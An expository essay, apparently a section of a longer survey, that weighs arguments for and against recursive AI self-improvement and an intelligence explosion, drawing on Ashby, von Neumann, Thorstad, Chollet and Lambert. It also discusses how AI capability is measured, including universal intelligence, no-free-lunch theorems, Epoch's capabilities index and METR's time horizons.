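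In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) object that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" lump together very different ambitions. They sort the work by how much people still do and by what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator or the research process. A chatbot that revises a draft answer improves the answer without changing the model behind it.

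Salvaggio compares a self-improving system with no outside input to a microphone that picks up its own speaker until the echoes build into a wall of noise. He argues that AI agents bring too little variety to the loop because they are copies with the same training. He also thinks that a model cannot yet generate equally good signals about every layer of its own architecture.

A howling microphone has a loop gain above 1, as Fermi's reactor did. The loop amplifies whichever pitch the room and the equipment happen to favour, and the music disappears. A closed AI loop might likewise strengthen the wrong thing. This is a serious worry, but it presupposes that the loop makes sense. Working loops are also less closed than the microphone comparison suggests. When Claude rewrites training code and times it, the result comes from the machine, not from Claude's opinion of the code.

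### Makers and what they make

An older objection is that a maker cannot make anything better than itself, because everything in the product must come from the maker. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), took this objection seriously. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he states it for machines as the claim that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can.

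Ashby answers by comparing selection with energy. A stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory turning, though a medieval engineer might have said that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than the man put in. The stoker supplies the small effort of lifting the coal and the coal supplies the rest, so energy is still conserved. Ashby thought that a small selection could set off a much larger one in the same way. Someone who needs a plumber, and knows only two, chooses between them, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

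Ashby's homeostat worked on this principle. It had four connected boxes and a mechanism that changed their settings whenever four needles failed to stay steady at the centre. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without knowing in advance which would work, and left the machine to find one that did.

Ashby had already asked this question about chess in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?". According to an editor's introduction to his papers, his answer was that a machine can show more design than its designer put in, provided it can use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then the person together with the environment. For chess, the answer is now known to be yes, since the best programs easily beat the people who wrote them.

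This refutes the objection as a claim of logic. It also shows that a machine can outdo its maker only if something supplies possibilities and something chooses among them. In Ashby's scheme, noise can supply the possibilities, but the designer still states what counts as a solution. The search may also take far too long. With a thousand components and a hundred options for each, trying every combination at one per second would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. If the machine can settle each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day. Ashby thought many real problems were partly separable in this way and saw this as a reason for hope, but he gave no estimate for any particular problem.

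Chess programs do not build other chess programs, but the mathematician John von Neumann studied machines that build machines. In lectures published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), he started from the impression that the old objection is true of artificial machines and that they can make only things simpler than themselves, as a lathe makes screws. Living things, however, have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations much more complicated ones. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

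The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* report that von Neumann considered copying alone trivial, since crystals copy themselves without becoming more complex, and that he was looking for the least complexity that evolution requires.

Von Neumann's design had to avoid an infinite regress. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete plan of itself. If the plan is part of the machine, the plan must include a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan in two ways. One part of the machine, the constructor, builds whatever a plan describes. Another, the copier, duplicates a plan without interpreting it. A controller has the copier duplicate the plan and the constructor build a new machine from it, then attaches the copy to the new machine. The plan describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. Zhang and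 colleagues note that a program that prints its own code has the same structure.

In von Neumann's scheme, improvement comes from random changes to the machine's plan. Suppose the machine has an extra part that does some useful job. If a change to the plan alters that part, the offspring inherit the alteration, and if the altered part does the job better, their line can do better too. A change that damages the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the machine sterile. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, confirms that von Neumann wanted machines whose tasks could become more complex as they evolved. Logic therefore does not require a product to be simpler than its maker. However, the changes in his scheme arise by chance, and the environment, rather than the machine, selects the good ones.

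### A threshold of self-knowledge

Zhang and colleagues apply von Neumann's threshold to AI. They conjecture that a system's attempts to improve itself will accumulate errors or level off if its self-modelling is below a critical level, and that each round can bring a real gain at or above that level. They call the required ability introspection, which is a system's capacity to simulate its own workings well enough to find and correct its faults. They think present language models have only fragments of it. If they are right, a more careful version of part of Benzon's objection holds, because a system without a good model of itself could not keep improving unaided.

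They prove something narrower than this. One theorem concerns a finite program that can compute and carry out any change to any part of itself, and can still do so afterwards. If nobody supplies such a program with its own code, it must contain a description of itself and the machinery to read that description. But a coding agent can open its own files, and a company can give a model the code that trained it, so neither the agent nor the model needs to contain such a description. Zhang and colleagues accept this but reply that such a system is not autonomous, which makes the result depend on a strict reading of "self". The theorem also covers only programs that can rewrite every part of themselves, and a system might improve for a long time while changing only some of its parts.

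In another theorem, they claim that an introspective program can reach every possible source code through a finite series of modifications, including programs that are worse than the original or do nothing. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and whatever modification rule leads to the target, although their own definition has the program apply the rule it already contains. A program whose rule was to leave its code alone would fit the definition but never reach any other source code. The proof does show that no part of such an architecture is permanently beyond modification, but it gives no reason to expect improvement.

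The claim that self-improvement degenerates below the threshold remains a conjecture, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They support it with experiments in which models revising their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, or do worse without outside feedback. But the models may simply have lacked a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues also observe that the most advanced self-modifying systems rely on external benchmarks to keep improving, which suggests that a good evaluator can make up for a poor self-model.

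The analogy with von Neumann is also strained. His machines cross the threshold once they can copy themselves, and blind mutation then produces the improvements. Zhang and colleagues place blind mutation below their threshold, among the processes that degenerate. By that standard, evolution should have degenerated long before it produced the human brain, since no earlier organism had a model of its own design.

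## The case that the idea is coherent but unsupported

Some critics accept that AI can help build better AI but see no good reason to expect the gains to compound for long. The philosopher David Thorstad argues for this view in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that defenders of the hypothesis expect after that.

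### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until they are far above people and control humanity's future. Some defenders put the minimum for this at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. Even exponential growth can take a long time to reach that level. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, but about 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years.

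Many defenders assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used such a model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with intelligence growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad compares this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extrapolated this growth to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model was roughly right about past growth but wrong about how long it would continue. Likewise, rapid progress in AI today is weak evidence that progress will stay rapid over many doublings.

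He calls the growth claim extraordinary, meaning it is improbable before considering the specific evidence for it. If so, showing that such growth is physically possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, would not be enough to make the claim credible.

### Reasons to expect the gains to shrink

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. Drug research shows this pattern: a billion dollars bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AI researchers might be better at finding ideas, and Thorstad agrees that they would cope more easily with the growing mass of existing knowledge. But he argues that they wouldn't remove the shortage of easy ideas, because it doesn't depend on who is looking.

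This is a good reason to expect each improvement to take more work, but each improvement may also let the AI do more work. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes 50% more research than the last, and also doubles the research the AI does in a month. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the times are 12, 18 and 27 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. His point therefore weakens the case for the prediction but doesn't refute it.

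He also expects bottlenecks. If an AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. A research team that spends 27 days of each month writing code and 3 waiting for a training run would still wait 3 days even if an AI wrote the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would be enormous, but the team would get it only once. For the gains to keep compounding, the wait would have to shrink too.

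*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses simulations to illustrate how slow tests delay an agent's work. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The two settings also differed slightly in other ways, and the delays were assumptions of the model. Luuk treats purely digital work as an exception because its tests can be fast. AI research is mostly digital, but its most informative tests include long training runs on scarce machines.

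Thorstad next points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly produces dangerous heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints mainly affect hardware, whereas Yudkowsky expected an AI to start by improving its own code. Thorstad suggests that software may also be near its best achievable performance, since people have worked on search methods and neural networks for a long time, but he doesn't estimate how much it could still improve.

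Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would conclude that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

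The games are a doubtful example of linear progress, because whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead about a hundred. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's therefore grows exponentially. This doesn't show that intelligence has kept pace with transistors, and it has no bearing on weather forecasts.

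### What is left of the defences

Thorstad then asks whether the published defences outweigh these doubts. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with a single comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis entirely in terms of design ability, but then the example would fail because it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

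Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the system's resistance to improvement, its recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

An intelligence explosion requires plenty of effort and low resistance for a long time. Bostrom gives several reasons why resistance might stay low. Engineers could tidy up a software copy of a human brain, train a system on more text, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad agrees that all of these would help but sees no reason to think they would make a machine far more intelligent than people. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example, and it has improved our abilities only to a limited degree. Bostrom also suggests that one missing insight might be enough, or that an AI's general reasoning might at some point become the main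 source of its own improvement. Thorstad thinks Bostrom is restating the hope of an explosion here without adding evidence for it.

Under the formula, growth is exponential if a system twice as intelligent contributes twice as much effort and resistance stays constant. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom instead assumes that resistance halves each time intelligence doubles. He supports this by imagining a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, which he says would be roughly in line with the historical record. Thorstad replies that the record is of chips, whose capacity is a poor measure of intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant, since by 2014 a doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971.

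I think Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is right. Bostrom's evidence suggests that resistance rises, in which case his own formula does not even yield exponential growth. But chips are only one input to AI, so the criticism removes an argument for explosive growth without showing that AI software is as hard to improve as chips.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply by philosophers to recent critics, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and faces less serious objections. Because the weak version claims less, it largely avoids Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. It also accommodates a position his paper leaves open, on which gains compound for a few years and then fade well short of a thousandfold increase. To meet his challenge directly, the reply offers empirical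 evidence that strong growth is plausible.

### Chollet and the example of science

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a November 2017 essay. The essay circulated as "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", but his website lists it under the milder title "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion".

In the essay's summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet writes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. He thinks the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits what people can do. If he is right, a better brain alone would achieve much less than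 defenders of an intelligence explosion expect.

Chollet's main example of a system that already improves itself is science. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he believes that science advances at a roughly linear pace, and Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects the same of intelligence as civilisation and AI advance. In a later interview (AI Podcast, *François Chollet*), he says that one can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive improvement is "absolutely a real thing". It typically does not explode, he says, because no system exists in isolation, and improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

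The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but was annoyed by much of the rest. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. Aaronson calls this trivial and thinks it reveals nothing useful about the limits of AI, because the problems people care about are not random. Chollet had also argued that exceptionally intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly exceptional things. Aaronson cites von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

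Yudkowsky answered the essay nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Like Aaronson, he thought the theorem irrelevant to a world as orderly as ours. He also argued that the environment can't be the only thing that matters, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as a child but never learns algebra.

Science is only weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, because it improves scientists' tools but not their brains. That weakens the analogy with AI, but Chollet's point about bottlenecks still holds, since even a smarter scientist has to wait for instruments such as telescopes.

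Chollet wrote before language models could do a useful share of AI research, so he had to argue from brains and the history of science. At an AI company in 2026, the models improve from one generation to the next, but the people who set their goals do not. How well the history of science predicts such a company's progress depends on how much those people still limit it.

### Lambert's frictions

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models have become central to building new models and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks the trend will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. An explosion requires a closed loop in which each model yields a bigger improvement than the last and the process loses no efficiency. Lambert expects friction to keep any of these conditions from holding.

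One obstacle is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments that lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, but a model with a lower loss may be no more useful. The last stages of training are even harder to automate. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge there is gaining the final 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

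Another friction is that each additional agent adds less. One researcher can benefit from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and a few people can handle thirty or forty. Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. The agents are also very similar, so they tend to try the same things. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of solving a problem and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is still 10%.

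Lambert also cites resources and politics as sources of friction. Somebody has to decide which projects get scarce computers, and companies are unlikely to give a model billions of dollars' worth of them to run experiments that no person oversees. He does not consider this friction large at present, but he expects it to remain however good the models become.

Lambert trains models, and his observations explain why faster coding need not mean equally faster progress, but they are not measurements. Friction alone also does not make growth linear. Suppose that each round of improvement would raise ability by 30% without friction, and that friction always wastes half of the gain. Ability still grows by 15% a round and doubles every five rounds. Growth becomes linear only if the wasted share rises as the system improves. Lambert believes it does, writing that loss and repetition increase as a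 company adds compute and agents, but his examples mostly describe current losses.

A reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The limit on how many tasks a person can invent may disappear if models learn to invent good ones. Lambert anticipates this and says that models will soon run into the same problem. He also doubts that they will discover whole new approaches rather than refine existing ones. If he is wrong about that, much of his case fails, because AI could then work on the frictions he describes.

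### The charge of marketing

A more cynical explanation for the popularity of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is that it attracts investors. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* describes Anthropic's post on the subject as potentially scary "because it's also great marketing". When OpenAI published two pieces about RSI on the same day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called it "RSI day" and suggested that RSI was the company's new AGI.

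The term "recursive self-improvement" attracts investment and is vague enough to be useful in marketing. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), a trade report, describes a new class of companies raising capital on the bet that a closed loop of AI improving AI is the fastest route to superintelligence. The report also aims to separate genuine recursion from "the marketing that now surrounds the word". Conitzer names four such start-ups, including Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two staff members of the organisation, which measures AI capabilities, write that conflicting definitions have caused a lot of confusion.

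Conitzer thinks scepticism about such claims is healthy, especially when companies are about to sell shares to the public, but he wonders whether any company would really base its marketing on how much damage its product could do. His point applies better to warnings than to promises, because a firm that says its models will soon build their own successors is also telling investors that it may pull ahead of everyone else, and the danger makes the technology sound more powerful.

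Conitzer's other points are stronger. Some of the people raising the alarm are leaving the companies, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer has the impression that many employees who warn of the risks are sincere, though he does not rest his argument on this. He also points to hacking incidents, which outsiders can check and which have already shown that AI's risks to cybersecurity are more than hype. He admits that there is less direct evidence for recursive self-improvement, and his own test, in which an AI trained a small and much weaker model, does not make up for this.

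Mohamed El Louadi makes the broadest form of the charge in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He calls the intelligence explosion a speculative hypothesis that a "speculative financial bubble" has amplified, and says talk of it distracts from the power of large technology companies. He also says that every self-improvement experiment had levelled off after one or two cycles, and that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply.

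The test results are poor evidence of a slowdown, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the best models were already close to that. The claim about experiments would matter more, but it covers the record only up to November 2025. Judging either one requires examining the evidence itself, and the bubble does not help with that.

Companies' motive to exaggerate is likewise a sound reason to give their claims less weight, especially when they report internal results that nobody else can inspect, but it is no reason to think the claims are false. I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1959, when there was no AI industry to finance, and his argument has the same strengths and gaps when a chief executive repeats it.

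### Who owes the evidence

Thorstad thinks that defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis need to provide evidence for it, and that without that evidence people should give it a low probability. One good reason, besides the size of the claim, is that a single stubborn bottleneck in any of the many rounds of improvement can slow growth. The rounds are not independent, though, because whatever lets an AI overcome one obstacle may help it with the next.

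Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows of a barrier just above the human level, so sceptics bear some of the burden of explaining what would change there. Thorstad can reply that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden barrier, because small declines in research productivity add up over many rounds.

The dispute depends partly on what one takes as the default. The METR staff members note that AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and ask whether to expect an acceleration. If the default is that the present trend continues, anyone who predicts acceleration needs evidence, but so does anyone who predicts that progress will soon stall. The trend would not necessarily continue by itself, since companies have sustained it by spending more and more on computers and researchers. If that spending stopped growing, AI might have to contribute a good deal just to keep progress at its present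 pace.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the claim. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both expect limits to recursive self-improvement. A student hackathon post by Nassim Arifette and Dabert instead lists "infinite feedback loops" and "unlimited resources" among the idea's assumptions, which makes it easy to dismiss. Predicting that AI will double the speed of AI research requires much less evidence than predicting a thousandfold increase in intelligence, and establishing the smaller claim does not establish the larger one.

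Conitzer asks instead for evidence that recursive self-improvement is safe. He argues that nobody can assert this while its risks are so poorly understood, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to start it. This is compatible with Thorstad's position, because a person could think an explosion unlikely, say a 5% chance, and still want strong evidence of safety before letting a company try to cause one.

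## Better by what measure

A thousandfold increase in intelligence requires a quantity that can grow a thousand times larger, and it isn't obvious that there is one. People compare AI systems by their results on tasks, and a new version may improve on some tasks and get worse on others. Suppose version A scores 60 in coding and 40 in forecasting, while version B scores 80 and 30. If the two skills count equally, B leads by 55 to 50. If forecasting counts for three quarters, A leads by 45 to 42.5. The scores don't determine the weighting, so someone has to choose one before either version can be called better overall.

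Improvement over many rounds also requires the weighting to stay the same. A company that cares mostly about coding might replace A with B. A year later, if it cared mostly about forecasting, it might replace B with a model with the same scores as A. It would have recorded an improvement each time and ended up where it began. With a fixed weighting this can't happen, because every accepted version has a higher total than all the versions before it.

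Recursive self-improvement suggests weighting an AI's skills by how much they speed up AI research, because each successor has to be better at making AI. But these weights change whenever a different part of the research becomes the bottleneck. A company can avoid this problem by measuring the outcome, such as how many months a team needs to halve the cost of training a given model.

### Better at everything

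Suppose version C scores 80 in coding and 40 in forecasting. It matches A in forecasting and beats it in coding, so no weighting puts A ahead. Real models often come close to this case, because models that do better on one kind of task tend to do better on others. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, compares this with human intelligence tests, where people's scores show the same pattern.

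"Better at everything" still has to refer to a particular set of tasks. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) considered every environment that a computer program can describe, where an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. They proved that no agent does at least as well as another in all of these environments and better in at least one. Whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards the first and penalises the second. For example, a chess program that always plays to win would do badly in a game whose aim is to lose.

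### Weighting every possible task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a weighting that covers all these environments at once. They started from an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
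- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

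There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have an equal share of the total. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On their measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it is excellent in one environment and useless in nearly all others. A crude program that remembers which actions brought rewards scores higher. AIXI, an idealised agent that always takes the action with the best expected reward, gets the maximum score, but no computer could run it.

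No computer can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment. The larger problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter define K relative to a "reference machine", and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) explains that choosing one is like choosing a programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, because the new language can include a translator for the old one. But each added bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose coding and forecasting were the only two environments, and one language described coding in 10 bits and forecasting in 12. Coding would count four times as much as forecasting, and B would beat A by 70 to 56. If another language reversed the two lengths, A would win by 44 to 40.

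Leike and Hutter showed that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of language. They constructed a language that gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular rule, but gives no reward after the agent first breaks it. An agent that follows the rule then scores close to the maximum, however foolish the rule is in other worlds. AIXI itself can score close to the minimum under a similarly chosen language. They called the measure "entirely subjective".

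*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that, for pure prediction, the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. For an agent that acts, the choice can still matter, because an agent that expects disaster from trying anything new never collects the evidence that would correct that expectation.

Legg and Hutter expected that for very intelligent agents, switching between simple languages would make little difference. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers some support with a practical test that uses random programs from a very simple language as environments. The results stayed much the same after minor changes to the language, but the test used only one basic language. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another problem, which remains even with a natural choice of language. An agent's score depends almost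 entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, though almost all environments take more. An AI laboratory presumably takes more too, so the measure would hardly reflect the abilities that self-improvement needs.

The formula answers the complaint that general intelligence has no definite meaning, because every agent has an exact score once someone fixes the language. It doesn't show that one language is the right one. It also can't represent an explosion as a steep curve, because no score can exceed 1. If an agent scores 0.6, no successor can score twice as high, however capable it is.

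### No free lunch

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, published in 1997, applies when every problem counts equally. Chollet cited it to support his view that intelligence is always specific to a particular situation. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) describes the theorem's setting as the set of all functions from one finite set to another. Each function is a search problem in which a method tries inputs to find a good output. Averaged over all the functions, every method that never repeats an input performs equally well.

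A case with three boxes shows why. Each box holds a prize or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements. One method opens the boxes from left to right, and another starts in the middle. Both find their first prize on the first try in four arrangements, on the second try in two, and on the third try in one. The remaining arrangement has no prize. No method can do better, because when all arrangements count equally, opening one box reveals nothing about the others. A similar theorem holds for learning. Averaged over all possible ways of sorting cases into two classes, every learning method is right about 50% of unseen cases, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains.

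No AI could improve its search method even once if we measured the method by its average performance over every possible problem, but by that measure a scientist also does no better than someone who guesses blindly. Nearly all possible problems are noise. Among all strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

Aaronson and Yudkowsky objected to Chollet that real problems have far more structure than random ones. Neural networks suit this structure well, according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If the left-hand box is usually empty, it is better to search the right-hand one first. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learning methods beat others when simpler problems get more weight.

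The theorem therefore rules out improvement averaged equally over all conceivable problems, which nobody needs. It also shows that a better method has to exploit some regularity in the world, and a system has to learn from evidence which regularities hold. The theorem doesn't limit how much those regularities allow a method to improve. It also counts only the number of tries, so a system that makes each try take less time or fewer resources improves even where the theorem applies.

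### The same versions, three curves

Even with a fixed weighting, scales that rank versions in the same order can show different patterns of growth. Suppose four successive versions score 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. The base-2 logarithms of these scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. A third scale might give the same versions 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so each gain is half the one before.

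Some scales represent real amounts better than others. Equal steps on a scale are meaningful if each unit always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. To show that an amount has doubled, the scale also needs a true zero. Water at 2°C is not twice as hot as water at 1°C, because 0°C is only the temperature at which water freezes. Length and money have a true zero, but intelligence has no agreed zero or unit.

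Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes that one machine can be 10% more intelligent than another, but whether gains appear to shrink depends on the scale used. In his example of shrinking gains, the machines never get far above the human starting point. On a scale that gives each machine one point more than its designer, the same series rises forever in a straight line. To tell whether gains fade or compound, both sides have to refer to what the machines can do, such as how long the tenth machine needs for a problem that took the first one a year.

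### Epoch's index and METR's time horizon

Two well-known charts of AI progress differ in this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, and rises in a roughly straight line. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and has doubled every few months.

Most models have taken only a minority of the 41 benchmarks, so their average scores are not comparable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, works out how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows this equation:

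score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty should score 27%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. It then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, two numbers it acknowledges are arbitrary.

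METR times people on software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a similar S-shaped curve to the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizons in this table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the index values come from Epoch AI's table of early September 2026.

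| Model | Released | Epoch's index | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |

The highest score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering came out. Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 162.5 in June 2026. The horizon METR measures doubled about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. That rate is very uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its horizon. METR's range for the model is 5 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a doubling every two to five months.

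The two charts are closely related. METR's equation uses the logarithm of the time horizon where Epoch's uses C, and METR then converts the logarithm back into minutes and hours. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to a sevenfold increase in the horizon every year.

Each scale has advantages. Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a horizon has doubled. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that METR ties its measure to something people can interpret. Epoch's index has no such tie, so it can combine many more kinds of test. The straight line on Epoch's chart is also a real finding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that its method uses no information about dates or computing power.

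But neither scale shows how fast capability itself grows. Epoch claims that its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* replies that the steps are equal because Epoch assumes every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

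The same essay suggests that METR's horizon may grow exponentially because it is measured in human time. If a slightly harder task takes people several times as long, steady gains in a model's ability will show up as repeated doublings of the horizon. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers completed some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to do them for timing.

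The choice of tasks matters here too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks have results a computer can score, involve no other agents and seldom penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the horizon on OpenAI's real research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

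### Claims that survive a change of scale

Changing the scale of a measure doesn't change how versions rank if the scores stay in the same order, but the ranking is only as reliable as the measurements. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, but their uncertainty ranges almost coincide, so either model could be ahead. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, found that the direction of two of its main results stayed the same when it replaced Epoch's index with another.

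How models rank can depend on the success rate required of them. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record when METR required a 50% success rate, with a time horizon of almost five hours. At 80%, its time horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

A prediction that an AI system will run a company's research without human help by 2030 is also right or wrong whichever scale of capability we use. So is a statement about how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. Epoch used its index to make the estimate, but the estimate compares amounts of compute, which have a true zero.

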